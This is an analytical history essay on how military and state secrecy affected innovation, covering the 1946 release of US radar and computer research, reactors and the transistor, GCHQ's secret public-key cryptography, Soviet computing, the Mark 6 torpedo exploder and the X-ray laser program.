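
### Wartime radar and computing research

The Pentagon's 1970 Task Force gave three cases in which openness had helped the United States. The first was the government's 1946 decision to release its wartime research on microwave electronics and computers. The Task Force thought this release had greatly increased the American lead in both fields.

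The release was generous. The wartime radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published its results in 28 volumes that any engineer could buy. The Army showed ENIAC, its new electronic computer, to the press in February 1946. That summer the University of Pennsylvania, where engineers had built the machine, taught a course on designing a better one.

Both fields then grew quickly, but they had other reasons to. Thousands of scientists had learned microwave engineering in the secret laboratories and took that knowledge to universities and companies when the war ended. The armed services kept paying for research. IBM called its first large scientific computer the Defense Calculator, and most of the 19 it built went to the government and defense contractors. Gross's data also support this, since the patent classes with the most secrecy orders, including radar, were already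 growing fast before the war.

Britain hid its own first electronic computers, the Colossus machines, which its codebreakers had used since 1944. The government dismantled most of them and said nothing about them in public until the 1970s. Yet a team in Manchester ran the first stored-program computer in June 1948, ahead of the Americans. Hiding Colossus did not cripple British computing, partly because some of the people who knew about it moved to universities and partly because the British could read American work. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge attended the end of the Pennsylvania course and had his own machine running in 1949.

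American openness therefore helped a follower too, although a friendly one. The release probably did speed up American work, mostly by reaching engineers who had not been in the wartime laboratories. But it can't be given sole credit for the American lead, because the money and the trained people arrived at the same time.

### Reactor research in the 1950s

The Task Force's second example was nuclear reactors. It said work on their peaceful uses sped up remarkably, at home and abroad, after the government declassified reactor research in the mid-1950s.

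The effect of openness is hard to separate here from the effects of other changes made at about the same time. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about reactors was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, and private companies could not own a reactor. A new act in 1954 let them own one under license. The government then waived charges for nuclear fuel in demonstration plants, and in 1957 it limited what a company would have to pay after an accident. In August 1955 it also presented a large amount of reactor research at a United Nations conference in Geneva.

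The pressurized-water reactor, which came to dominate the industry, also began in secret. Admiral Rickover's naval program developed it for submarines, and the *Nautilus* sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. Shippingport, the first large American nuclear power station, opened in December 1957 with a reactor descended from a design for an aircraft carrier. American utilities did not order reactors in large numbers until the mid-1960s, a decade after the release.

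Openness was still probably necessary for a civilian industry. A utility would be foolish to buy a machine its own engineers could not study, and insurers and local officials needed to know what might go wrong. But the Task Force claimed a benefit only for peaceful reactors. The Navy advanced under secrecy, which suggests that a well-funded military program with a clear goal could make progress without the release.

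### The transistor

The third example, the transistor, is better. It is a small solid device that amplifies and switches electric currents, and it replaced the hot, fragile vacuum tube. Two physicists at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, made the first one in December 1947. Bell showed it to military officers in June 1948, about a week before announcing it publicly. The officers considered classifying it and decided not to.

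Bell then taught others to use its invention. In September 1951 it held a meeting, mainly on what transistors could do, for about 300 people from the armed services, their contractors and universities. In April 1952 it ran a longer course on how to make transistors for a few dozen American and allied firms that had paid a $25,000 advance on royalties. So the physics was public and the manufacturing methods went to paying licensees, which is close to what the Task Force recommended for military research in general.

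One of the licensees was Texas Instruments, a small company that had made instruments for oil exploration. In 1954 it produced a silicon transistor, which worked at higher temperatures than the usual germanium ones and so suited military equipment. In 1958 one of its engineers, Jack Kilby, built an early integrated circuit, which puts several components on a single piece of material. Robert Noyce at Fairchild, a company founded in 1957, soon designed a version that was easier to manufacture. The armed forces were among the first big customers. These important advances came from outside the laboratory that had invented the transistor, and neither company would have been an obvious choice for the access list if the officers of 1948 had classified the invention.

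Money and demand also mattered. The Army helped pay for early production lines, and the military bought between a third and a half of American semiconductors in the second half of the 1950s. Bell also had a reason to be generous, because the government had sued its parent company in 1949 for abusing its monopoly. If the transistor had been secret, military demand would still have existed and might have produced a few good suppliers, but it is much less likely that so many companies would have tried different materials and methods. Openness and military money probably worked together, with the buyers rewarding whichever licensee solved a problem first.

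Classification would not have protected the idea for long either, because two German physicists working in Paris, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, independently built a similar device in 1948. Secrecy would have slowed development in the United States for years to hide something others had already found.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

We can only guess what effect secrecy would have had on the transistor. Public-key cryptography is a major invention that a government did keep secret, and outsiders later reinvented it openly.

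Two people who want to exchange coded messages traditionally need the same secret key, and someone has to deliver it safely. If every pair among 1,000 users needs its own key, the group needs 499,500 keys. In January 1970, James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that people could exchange coded messages without sharing a secret key. The receiver could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one secret for unlocking them. Ellis showed that this was possible in principle but could not find a practical way to do it.

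Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one in 1973. The receiver picks two large prime numbers and publishes only their product, N. The sender turns the message into a number M, raises it to the power N, and sends the remainder after dividing by N:

C = M^N mod N

With the primes 3 and 5, N is 15. To send the number 2, the sender calculates 2^15, which is 32,768, divides it by 15, and sends the remainder, 8. The receiver, who knows the primes, can work out that raising 8 to the seventh power will recover the message. The result is 2,097,152, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 15. An eavesdropper would first have to split N into its primes, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer when N is hundreds of digits long.

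In 1974 a colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a related method that lets two people agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ made little use of these methods. The calculations were slow on the computers of the time, and nobody could prove the methods secure. In a 1976 report, Williamson admitted that he had come to doubt the whole theory.

In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the general idea along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, found the system that became known as RSA, which is very close to Cocks's. Neither group knew of the British work, which GCHQ did not reveal until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

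| Step | At GCHQ | In the open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of a public key | January 1970 | November 1976 | Nearly 7 years |
| A practical system based on primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | January 1974 | November 1976 | Nearly 3 years |

Outsiders took about five months to get from the general idea to a practical system, compared with nearly four years at GCHQ. Their advantages included better computers and the chance to discuss the problem with anyone interested. Diffie and Hellman also described digital signatures, which let a receiver check who wrote a message, and RSA provided a practical way to make them. The papers GCHQ has released contain nothing similar. Mathematicians around the world then spent years trying and failing to break RSA, which gave users a reason to trust it that Williamson never had.

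Britain's universities and companies lost the chance to start that work about three and a half years earlier. Britain also lost the credit, and perhaps some money. The MIT group's American patent lasted from 1983 to 2000 and became the basis of a successful company. Britain's commercial loss was probably smaller than that company's success suggests, because most of the demand came with the internet in the 1990s. A British firm selling public-key systems in 1974 would have found few customers with computers fast enough to run them.

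GCHQ had a real reason to keep quiet, because its job included reading foreign messages and good public codes would make that harder. Publishing Cocks's system in 1973 would have made it available to every foreign government. Secrecy delayed that by three or four years. Nobody outside the agency can say how much extra intelligence the delay allowed it to gather, but it may be very little, since few governments could have adopted the method so early.

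The agency could have published the mathematics and kept its most valuable secrets: which foreign codes it could break, how its own machines worked, and where it planned to use the new method. If that was too risky, it could have told a few cleared people at British universities and computer companies, as the American government let its wartime contractors share inventions. It did neither, and kept the secret for twenty years after RSA was public. The extra years of secrecy did British inventors little further harm, since they could read the American papers, but gave Britain hardly any protection.

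## Whether secrecy held back Soviet computing

In the early 1950s the Soviet government hid the fact that it had any electronic computers, whereas GCHQ hid one invention in a country with open universities. Western research on computers was already appearing in journals, partly because of the American release of 1946, so a Soviet engineer could often learn more about an American machine than about a Soviet one in the same city.

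In September 1950 Mikhail Lavrentyev, the director of the main computing institute in Moscow, told his staff that they were 10 to 15 years behind the Americans and had to catch up in five. He was exaggerating, since the US Army had shown ENIAC to the press less than five years earlier. But the Soviet Union was behind, and it mostly stayed behind. Secrecy was one of several possible reasons.

### Four computers built for the military

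In *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, Gerovitch (2001) used Moscow archives and participants' accounts to reconstruct how the first Soviet computers came about. Two of them began as small projects with little official support. Sergei Lebedev's group in Kiev, with 12 designers and 15 technicians, finished MESM in December 1951. It was the first working computer in continental Europe that stored its program in memory, and it came about three and a half years after the Manchester machine. In Moscow, Isaak Bruk and his group of nine had M-1 running early in 1952. One member remembered the project as "semi-legal", almost Bruk's private hobby.

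The government became serious about digital computers once it believed the military needed them. In January 1950 it issued a secret decree that started two large projects. Lavrentyev's institute in the Academy of Sciences would build BESM, and the Ministry of Machine-Building and Instrument Construction would build Strela.

| Machine | Builder | In use | Main early users |
|---|---|---|---|
| MESM | Lebedev's group, Kiev | December 1951 | Weapons mathematicians who traveled from Moscow |
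| M-1 | Bruk's laboratory, Moscow | Early 1952 | Nuclear weapons mathematicians |
| Strela | The ministry | 1953 | Nuclear and missile researchers, later the armed forces |
| BESM | The Academy | 1955, at the Academy's new computation center | Mostly military clients |

Civilian scientists got very little time on these machines. In September 1955 the Academy set up a commission to settle disputes over its computers, and the commission recommended reserving at least 20 percent of the time for unclassified work. Its members, all leading defense researchers, mostly ignored the recommendation and often divided the hours among themselves. The cosmonaut Georgi Grechko, who worked on BESM in the mid-1950s, recalled that nuclear scientists used it by day and missile designers by night. Astronomers got perhaps five minutes, and the chemical industry half an hour.

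Gerovitch thinks that official silence and clearance rules kept civilians off computers even more than the shortage of machine time did. His own evidence makes this doubtful. In December 1955 a division that did calculations for nuclear weapons and missiles received 140 hours of computer time but demanded at least 50 a week, about 220 a month. If weapons researchers could not get the hours they wanted, an astronomer with full clearance would hardly have done better. Secrecy may have done more harm to people who never learned what the machines could do and so never asked for more of them.

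### Who could learn about the machines

In 1949 Fedor Maiorov, who headed a department of computing machines at a Moscow institute, sent a publisher the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers. Glavlit, the censorship office, blocked it, although Maiorov had used only published Soviet and foreign literature and had left out the designs of Soviet devices. After two years he appealed to the Communist Party's Central Committee, which consulted the ministry that was building the Strela computer. The ministry answered that only the military publishing house could print the book, and only as a classified work. Party officials agreed.

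This is the clearest case in Gerovitch's research of secrecy slowing the country without denying its rivals anything. The Americans could have learned almost nothing from the book, but Soviet students lost at least two years and would then have needed permission to read it.

Soviet readers could still learn about computers from open Western sources. In 1949 a Soviet mathematics journal published a complete outline of the stored-program design, taken from such sources. In 1952 a specialized rocketry journal printed a translation of a long Western review of electronic computers. The translation became a basic text for the first programming course at Moscow State University. Western openness therefore offset some of the harm done by Soviet secrecy.

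The ministry and the Academy, which were competing to have their own machines mass-produced, shared little technical information. In 1955 an engineer at the Academy's institute complained, "We know more about foreign scientific research than about the domestic one." Gerovitch suspects that ministry officials used classification as a pretext to hide technical details from the Academy.

The government deliberately paid for two machines, so secrecy did not cause the duplication. A second design can also be useful in case the first fails. But Gerovitch describes nobody who passed useful ideas between the BESM and Strela teams, as Pentagon officials did between the stealth teams. He also doesn't name a problem that one team solved and the other had to solve again. Without such examples, it is unclear how much work the well-documented barrier between the teams wasted.

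The two sides also fought over publicity. In August 1951 Lavrentyev complained to the Central Committee that a newspaper article made Soviet computing look about ten years behind American computing. He had told his own staff roughly the same thing a year earlier. In September the minister, Petr Parshin, complained that the article gave away too much. He wanted nothing about calculating machines to appear in the press, on the radio or in cinemas without his ministry's knowledge, and he got his way.

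The Academy tried again after Stalin's death. In July 1954 it declassified the existence of BESM, hoping to prove that the machine was better than Strela, and soon showed it to visitors from India. The ministry objected that only a state commission could declassify a computer, and the Central Committee put off a public announcement. That December Dmitry Panov, the deputy director of the Academy's institute, argued in a classified report that denying the existence of Soviet computers was almost like denying that the country had railroads.

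A Soviet delegation first announced the machines in October 1955, at a conference in Darmstadt, West Germany, when MESM had been working for nearly four years. The delegation gave some technical details of BESM and a newer computer, Ural. The Soviet press could not report on the machines until later.

### Secret records of secret papers

Computers were a small part of what the Soviet state kept secret. Mark Harrison, an economic historian at the University of Warwick, has studied the whole system for two decades. *Secrecy and State Capacity* (Harrison 2017) explains that every significant organization had a "first department", which stored secret papers and handled secret correspondence under the supervision of the security police. The department tracked each secret document from its creation until it was destroyed or archived.

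These records were secret too. A clerk who wrote a receipt for a secret report created another secret document, which someone then had to register. Harrison calls the result a "secrecy multiplier".

As a hypothetical example, if every three secret documents need one tracking record, and those records are also secret, then 100 documents need about 33 records, which need about 11 more, and so on. The office ends up with about 150 documents, a third of which are tracking records.

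Harrison used keywords to classify 1,003 files from 1954 to 1982 in the archive of the Lithuanian KGB, the Soviet security police in that republic. Records for tracking secrets made up at least a third of the archived paperwork and were the largest single category, ahead of police work. That share was about ten times his estimate of the comparable burden of American secrecy in 2010.

He warns that the KGB may not have archived a representative sample of its papers, and that a third of the paper need not mean a third of the working time. Other ministries may have produced a smaller share. A computing laboratory probably spent far less effort on its files than a secret police office did, even though it had to follow the same rules. The figure is good evidence that Soviet secrecy created a lot of extra work, but it doesn't measure how much secrecy slowed the engineers.

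Secrecy also let officials hide things from other parts of the government. In the 1930s weapons designers used it to fend off competitors and even the military buyers who were supposed to order their products. Factory managers refused to tell the defense ministry what weapons cost to make, although the law tied prices to costs. Harrison, in *Secrecy*, quotes the Leningrad party chief, Andrei Zhdanov, complaining in 1936 that the people responsible for new production lines did not know what the programs were. He thought enemies found out sooner than the party's own people. Parshin's ministry did much the same when it kept the Academy from learning about Strela.

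Clearance rules probably wasted talent too. In 1973 the KGB in Soviet Lithuania rejected about 7 percent of the people whom managers put forward. Harrison examined the KGB's information on 79 people who held senior jobs in one city despite marks against them in their files. Of the 128 items against them, only three concerned their own recent behavior. Most concerned relatives, childhood or events at least twenty years earlier. The rules must have held back some good engineers for reasons unrelated to their work or loyalty, but these 79 people kept their jobs, which suggests that officials often had to apply the rules loosely.

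By the 1980s secrecy had hidden the size of the defense budget even from the people in charge of it. The official figure for 1980 was 17.1 billion rubles, while the CIA's estimate was 94 billion. When Mikhail Gorbachev's officials tried to work out the true total, they could not produce a believable number because so many hidden subsidies had distorted the prices of weapons. A government that doesn't know what its weapons cost can't easily tell whether another missile computer is worth more than another hundred engineers in civilian industry.

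### The secrecy law of 1947

In June 1947 Stalin sharply raised the penalties for officials who gave away secrets through carelessness. Spies already faced the harshest punishments, so the law mainly frightened ordinary administrators. According to Harrison, the immediate cause was the unauthorized disclosure in the West of some promising Soviet medical research.

The Soviet government's instructions of March 1948 told officials how to handle both "secret" and "top secret" documents. The instructions themselves were top secret, so officials with only the lower clearance could not read the rules they had to obey.

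Harrison studied the law's effects in the ministry that ran the forced-labor camps, because the location and even the existence of each camp were state secrets. A camp commander could not order food, arrange a railway delivery or pay a bill without telling someone that his camp existed, which was now dangerous. Commanders wrote to their superiors so that the superiors would share the blame. The superiors consulted other agencies and set up working groups, which discussed solutions for years and adopted none.

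The camps' business slowed for a while but never stopped, because frightened officials found ways around the law and eventually got used to it. Harrison estimates that they lost many thousands of hours of work but does not say by what percentage the camps slowed. Following the law literally would have closed the camps, so the text of a secrecy rule can be a poor guide to how much it slows people down.

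The same kind of fear seems to have caused Maiorov's trouble with the censors. He wrote that Glavlit had confiscated a reference book on a similar subject and was now refusing to publish his, "fearing that something might happen". Gerovitch does not connect this with the law of 1947, but a censor had little to gain from approving a harmless textbook and could lose a great deal. In 1949 Stalin turned against Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of the state planning agency, and investigators found that the agency had lost secret papers. The government executed Voznesensky and many of his subordinates on that charge.

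### Other reasons for the Soviet lag

In May 1950 a Moscow newspaper attacked the American idea of "thinking machines", and other writers turned this into a campaign against cybernetics. Cybernetics, a new field founded by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, compared control and communication in machines, animals and societies. Soviet critics called it a false science that served imperialism. Computer engineers protected themselves by presenting their machines as mere calculators and writing "storage" instead of "memory".

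The campaign against cybernetics hindered the use of computers more than their construction. Censors usually let technical books through, and most Russian translations came out within two years of the original, with politically dangerous comparisons removed. Wiener's *Cybernetics* took ten years. Biologists and economists had good reason to avoid computers while the campaign lasted, regardless of the secrecy rules. In 1954 one of Bruk's engineers, Nikolai Matiukhin, called for using computers in economic planning, as American companies used them in business. Three years later he was working on a computer network for air defense. Bruk's laboratory began its first machine for economic work only in the late 1950s.

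Manufacturing was a separate weakness. Vacuum tubes were scarce, and publishing the design of BESM would not have increased the supply. Bruk got enough tubes for M-1 only because Sergei Sobolev, a senior mathematician in the nuclear weapons program, used his special authority to obtain them. Soviet factories later had similar trouble making reliable transistors and integrated circuits in large numbers.

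Rivalry between the ministries could also do harm without any secrecy. Members of Lebedev's team later recalled that the ministry kept the best memory tubes for Strela, which left BESM with a slower memory until about 1955. According to Gerovitch's Nautilus essay *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), each industrial ministry in the 1970s built its own information system, incompatible with the others, because none wanted to share information or power. Secrecy rules gave such ministries a respectable excuse for not sharing, but they would probably have found another excuse without the rules.

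In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to base its main civilian computers on IBM's System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964. Factories in the Soviet bloc began producing the copies in the early 1970s. The decision, which Lebedev opposed, gave Soviet users access to much of IBM's software but tied much of the industry to a design that was already several years old. Secrecy may have contributed to the decision, since the separate Soviet teams had built many incompatible machines with little common software, but the teams also served different ministries with different needs. The lag of the 1970s and 1980s is therefore weak evidence about the effects of secrecy in the early 1950s.

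### Fast computers built in secret

Soviet engineers built very good computers even when they worked in secret. Officials chose Strela over BESM in 1954, and industry made seven Strelas, but an improved BESM became the fastest computer in Europe, at roughly 8,000 operations a second compared with about 2,000 for Strela. Lebedev's BESM-6, in production from 1968, reached about a million operations a second.

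Missile defense is even better evidence that secrecy doesn't cripple research. In 1958 Lebedev's institute finished the M-40, a computer for the first Soviet anti-missile system. The M-40 performed 40,000 operations a second, twice as many as the M-20, a general-purpose machine that the institute finished a few months later under less strict secrecy. In March 1961 the test system used the M-40 to guide an interceptor that destroyed a ballistic missile's warhead with conventional explosives.

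It also had more money and higher priority for scarce parts. Lavrentyev's whole institute had 60 people when it opened in 1948, and by April 1952 Lebedev's laboratory alone had almost 150. Gerovitch mentions the historian Loren Graham's provocative conclusion that money mattered more than freedom to the success of Soviet science. The M-40 fits this conclusion well. It shows that a government can get excellent results in secret if it funds the work generously, but it doesn't show how much sooner the engineers would have finished if they could have talked to more people.

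Under Stalin, secrecy may even have protected some researchers from the worse danger of political control. Another historian, David Holloway, writes that political control was looser in closed weapons laboratories and that scientists there could exchange ideas freely. Libraries withdrew Wiener's book after the attacks of 1950, but military research libraries kept it in their classified sections. In August 1955, three military computing specialists who had read it there published the article that began the rehabilitation of cybernetics. In an open society, they could have read the book without access to a secret library.

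### Whether military need explains the secrecy

Dmitry Fomin, an economist in Novosibirsk, has published two replies to Harrison's 2023 book *Secret Leviathan*. Harrison argued that the Bolsheviks brought habits of conspiracy with them from the revolutionary underground, and that secrecy protected their dictatorship. In *The Myth of Leviathan* (2024), Fomin answers that the main cause of Soviet secrecy was the danger of war. He writes that all the major powers hid economic information during World War II, and that the Soviet Union differed mainly in staying mobilized much longer.

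Fomin's best evidence is the timing. The Soviet government published many statistics in the 1920s, when the old conspirators were in power, though secrecy should have been strictest then if it came from their underground habits. He dates the tightening of secrecy to 1932, after Japan had occupied Manchuria and Soviet military spending had risen from 2.3 to 8.2 percent of national output in two years. He sees some relaxation from 1957, when the country was close to having missiles that could reach the United States. He also notes that losing or disclosing secret documents could bring up to ten years in prison from November 1943, during the war, so the law of 1947 was not the first of its kind.

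*The history of secrecy in the context of wars* (Fomin, 2026) adds a reason why a government might hide facts that look harmless. In 1936 a flood wrecked a small factory in Pittsburgh that made springs for aircraft propellers. No other factory made them, and American aircraft production stopped. An enemy who had a complete list of a country's factories could find such weak points and bomb them. This is a good argument for hiding where a country makes its springs or vacuum tubes, but not for classifying a textbook based on published literature or keeping the Academy's engineers ignorant of Strela when both teams were working for the same armed forces.

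The timing does not always support Fomin either. Harrison notes that the Soviet government falsified its military budget from 1930, when it wanted to look peaceful at disarmament talks, and returned to truthful figures in 1936, when the danger of war was growing. It disclosed its computers in 1955, during the political thaw after Stalin's death and two years before Fomin's turning point. Military danger probably explains much of the rise and fall of Soviet secrecy, and the interests of ministries and party leaders explain a good deal of the rest.

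Harrison's book warns against a return to Soviet secrecy, while Fomin wants the Russian government to learn from it in the war with Ukraine. Their main disagreement is about why the Soviet state kept so many secrets. Even if Fomin is entirely right about that and the country needed the secrecy, it could still have slowed Soviet engineers as much as Harrison thinks.

### Why a follower has less to gain

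The Soviet Union was mostly a follower in computing, and this changes the accounting. Let s now be the share of its own speed that the follower loses through its secrecy, and d the share that the leader loses because it cannot see the follower's work. The leader's pace is 1 and the follower's is f, as before. The gap between them then grows each year by

(1 − d) − f × (1 − s), which equals (1 − f) + (f × s − d).

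Secrecy helps the follower catch up only if it takes more speed from the leader than from the follower. If the follower moves at 0.9 of the leader's pace and secrecy slows it by a tenth, the leader would have to lose more than 9 percent of its speed. American computer designers did not need the Soviet BESM to make progress, so their loss was probably close to zero. A follower occasionally has something the leader badly wants, as the Soviets did with Ufimtsev's theory of radar scattering, but in computing the Americans had much less to learn from the Soviets than the Soviets had to learn from them.

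As with codes, Soviet leaders could have good reasons to hide a computer even if hiding it did nothing for their place in the race. If the Americans had known exactly how well the M-40 could track a warhead, they could have designed missiles to defeat it.

Secrecy has different tradeoffs for a country in the lead, because its rivals have more to gain from reading its work. The Soviet record shows that secrecy can delay a textbook by years and keep two teams in one city from learning from each other, but it does not show whether the United States would have kept a longer lead by hiding its own computers. The Soviet Union may have been ahead in missile defense, but nobody has shown how much time American engineers lost because they could not study the M-40.

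## Whether secrecy keeps out critics, testers and users

In 1961 the Soviet missile-defense team showed that its secret computer worked by using it to destroy a real warhead in flight. But the US Navy, which had sunk one old submarine with its secret torpedo device in a 1926 test, ran no comparable test before entering World War II. Its crews discovered most of the faults while firing at Japanese ships.

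### The Navy's magnetic torpedo exploder

An exploder sets off a torpedo's warhead. Older ones worked on contact, but the Mark 6 could also respond to the way a steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field. Coils picked up the change, vacuum tubes amplified it, and the device released a firing pin. The Navy wanted its torpedoes to explode underneath ships, where there was no armor. An explosion there could break a ship's keel, so one torpedo might do as much damage as several, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

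The Bureau of Ordnance, which supplied the Navy's weapons, began the project in June 1922 at its torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island. In May 1926 it tried the exploder on an old submarine. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the bureau's official history, says the first shot sank it. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* counts two live shots, one of which passed under the submarine without exploding. Until the war, the bureau did not fire another magnetic torpedo at a target it meant to destroy.

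The fleet did not know that the Mark 6 existed. The bureau gave ships a dummy, the Mark 5, which was identical except that it lacked the secret feature. A small group at Newport did all the assembly and testing in seclusion, and even the people working on the mechanism had only a vague idea of what it was. The bureau feared that enemies who learned of it would find countermeasures or redesign their hulls. But the secrecy denied rivals very little, because Britain, Germany and Italy all had their own magnetic exploders before the war, and Japan thought them impractical.

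Secrecy deprived the Navy of many tests of the Mark 6 exploder at no extra cost. In peacetime exercises, crews set their torpedoes to run under the target to avoid damage. They would have used the Mark 6 in the same way, so each practice shot could have shown whether it went off at the right moment. If one exploder in ten went off early, two test shots would have an 81 percent chance of missing the fault, while fifty practice shots would have about a 0.5 percent chance.

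In 1939 Newport reported that some exploders were going off early for reasons it could not explain. The bureau sent a physicist, who found four causes in about a week and reported that the responsible engineers were not using proper tests. The improvements the bureau ordered were inadequate. In the summer of 1941 its chief, Admiral William Blandy, began training selected officers on the exploder and issued a limited number to the fleet. This was too late for crews to find the faults before the war.

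American submarines then had three separate problems.

| Fault | Part of the secret exploder? | What the Navy did | Time after Pearl Harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torpedoes ran about 10 feet too deep | No | Told crews to allow for the error | 8 months |
| Magnetic feature went off too early | Yes | Switched it off in most of the Pacific, then in the Southwest Pacific | 19 months, then about 28 |
| Firing pin jammed in a direct hit | Yes | Fitted a lighter pin and a stronger spring | More than 19 months |

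Each fault made the next one harder to see. Nobody could tell whether the magnetic feature worked while torpedoes ran far below their targets, and crews had less reason to suspect the firing pin while they relied on the magnetic feature. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a huge Japanese tanker and claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvos exploded.

The depth gear was not part of the secret device, yet its fault also went undetected for years. Newport measured its torpedoes' running depth with a recorder that made the same error as the depth gear. Its practice warheads were lighter than the real ones so that the torpedoes would float at the end of a run and Newport could recover them. When test shots through nets gave a different depth from the recorder, the testers believed the recorder.

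The bureau also ignored users who had found the fault. During exercises off California in 1938, half of one destroyer command's torpedoes failed to work properly. Many surfaced with mud on their heads, so they had hit the bottom, 90 feet down. The bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance. If crews had found faults in the Mark 6 in the 1930s, the bureau might have blamed the crews for those too.

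Tight budgets are a weaker excuse for the exploder than for the torpedo as a whole, because the bureau had protected the exploder project from the worst of the cuts. Blandy wrote in 1943 that much of the testing could have been done years earlier, even with peacetime funds. He ordered the Navy never again to adopt a torpedo device as standard without testing it in conditions close to battle.

Wartime evidence was confusing enough to give the bureau some excuse. Crews believed that about 10 percent of their shots went off early, while the bureau estimated at most 2 percent. Through a periscope, an early explosion could look like a hit. Some captains reported hits with more than 60 percent of their torpedoes and others with fewer than 10 percent, so the bureau could reasonably wonder whether the captains were at fault. The magnetic exploder was also extremely complicated, and the German navy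 had serious trouble with its own version off Norway in 1940.

Secrecy was probably the main reason the fleet could not try the magnetic feature for 15 years. It contributed less to the jammed firing pin. Newport had noticed the friction in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring, but then the Navy made its torpedoes faster without repeating the tests. A few live shots against a steel plate would have exposed this fault without revealing the exploder to anyone outside Newport.

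Newport's craftsmen also kept many details of how to build a torpedo only in their memories or in a foreman's notebook. When a new plant in Illinois began making destroyer torpedoes, it had defects and delays until the Navy had gathered the missing information. Nobody had classified the notebooks, but the missing details slowed production just as a secrecy rule might have.

### The X-ray laser's faulty measurements

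The X-ray laser had several qualified critics, all with security clearances, while the Mark 6 had almost none. Physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory wanted to use a nuclear explosion to power X-ray beams that could destroy missiles in flight, and the idea became part of Reagan's missile-defense program. According to Westwick, some of the laser's key concepts came from a Soviet laser conference that a Livermore physicist had attended.

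After each underground nuclear test, the scientists had to work out the power, color, spread and timing of a very brief beam. The beam was so intense that it affected the instrument measuring it, which made its absolute power uncertain. Reviewers agreed that the laser had worked in the basic sense of producing laser light, but it was much harder to tell whether it could ever be bright enough for a weapon.

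In December 1983 Edward Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that three measured factors were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions. He considered the laser ready for engineering. A year later he wrote to the arms negotiator Paul Nitze about an improved version that still existed mainly in theory. He said a single device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the Soviet Union's entire land-based missile force.

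*Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a review by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, reports that Roy Woodruff, the Livermore manager responsible for the program, drafted two letters of correction. In the one to Keyworth, he wrote that the agreement with predictions was only qualitative and that the laser was not ready for engineering. In the one to Nitze, he called a weapon like Teller's "Not impossible, but very unlikely." Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that he not send the letters, and he didn't.

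Woodruff did explain his views to Keyworth and Nitze in person. He did not reach Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, who had received a similar letter from Teller. But Woodruff's own statements were not always much more cautious than Teller's. In a January 1984 memorandum, he said two of the three factors were in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions."

In April 1985 Lowell Wood, another Livermore physicist, briefed CIA director William Casey on the laser's energy and efficiency, using test results that Livermore later found to be incorrect. The laboratory presented results to the missile-defense office in June and had to correct them in another briefing in July, according to GAO's *SDI Program* (1986). Livermore's own scientists had questioned the data's accuracy while analyzing it, and the laboratory rearranged some of its instruments.

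A November 1985 article in the *Los Angeles Times* reported that scientists at Livermore, at Los Alamos and in JASON, a group that advises the Pentagon, had all identified serious technical problems. GAO interviewed the critics named in the article and found that they were all program participants or peer reviewers. They generally supported the research but thought it had problems to solve. People inside the secret system had therefore found the mistake without help from outsiders.

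According to the newspaper, the first critical review dated from August 1984, 11 months before the corrected briefing. During those months, Teller wrote to Nitze and McFarlane, and Wood briefed Casey. Eleven months is not especially long for difficult physics, and openness might not have shortened it much, since no university could have set off a nuclear bomb to repeat the experiment. But physicists elsewhere might have noticed sooner that X-rays could distort such an instrument.

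Openness would have made more difference to what officials believed in the meantime. Teller made his claims privately to some of the most powerful people in the government, and very few people were allowed to know enough to contradict him. Batzel, not a secrecy rule, stopped Woodruff's letters. But if the work had been open, Woodruff or a rival laboratory could have published the objections without Batzel's help. The episode resembles what Kantrowitz called a cherished error, because the optimists had prestige and access to the White House.

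The official reviews largely cleared Teller and Wood. GAO found that Livermore's official statements were similar to most of those Woodruff objected to, and that scientists at the laboratory disagreed about whether the challenged statements were accurate. Two reviewers for the Department of Energy, George Dacey and John Foster, concluded that Teller and Wood were optimistic but had spoken as individuals. The officials who received the claims told Foster they had not felt misled.

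These reviews had limits. GAO used Livermore's official statements as its standard of comparison without checking whether they were correct, and Foster had helped found the laboratory and later run it. In 1986 GAO agreed with the department that the instruments had no "design flaw" as such, but could not explain why in an unclassified report. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989) reports that GAO stood by its 1988 review after a congressman demanded a retraction.

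The department wanted to speed up the research, partly because the Soviet Union might build such a laser first. For fiscal year 1986 the Pentagon proposed a one-time transfer of $62 million to the weapons laboratories, mostly to Livermore, on top of the $38 million it was already providing. Two members of Congress asked whether the next test should wait until the instruments were fixed. GAO saw no need to wait, but the detailed answer was classified. George Miller, who succeeded Woodruff, told GAO that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still was not, and Livermore never turned it into a weapon.

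### Stealth aircraft inside and outside the fence

Stealth aircraft show that a strictly secret program can test its work properly. The Air Force had a range in New Mexico where engineers could measure very faint radar reflections from a model aircraft. The Pentagon also made Lockheed and Northrop compete, and Northrop lost the first contest because its design compromised between flying well and having a small radar signature. The contest gave each company a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's design, although few outsiders could watch.

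The secrecy was still expensive. Westwick estimates that security added perhaps 15 percent to the cost of the B-2, which would account for about $5.8 billion of the $44.7 billion the United States paid for its first 20 bombers. The estimate is rough, since he gives no calculation for it, and it leaves out any harm done by preventing colleagues from talking to each other.

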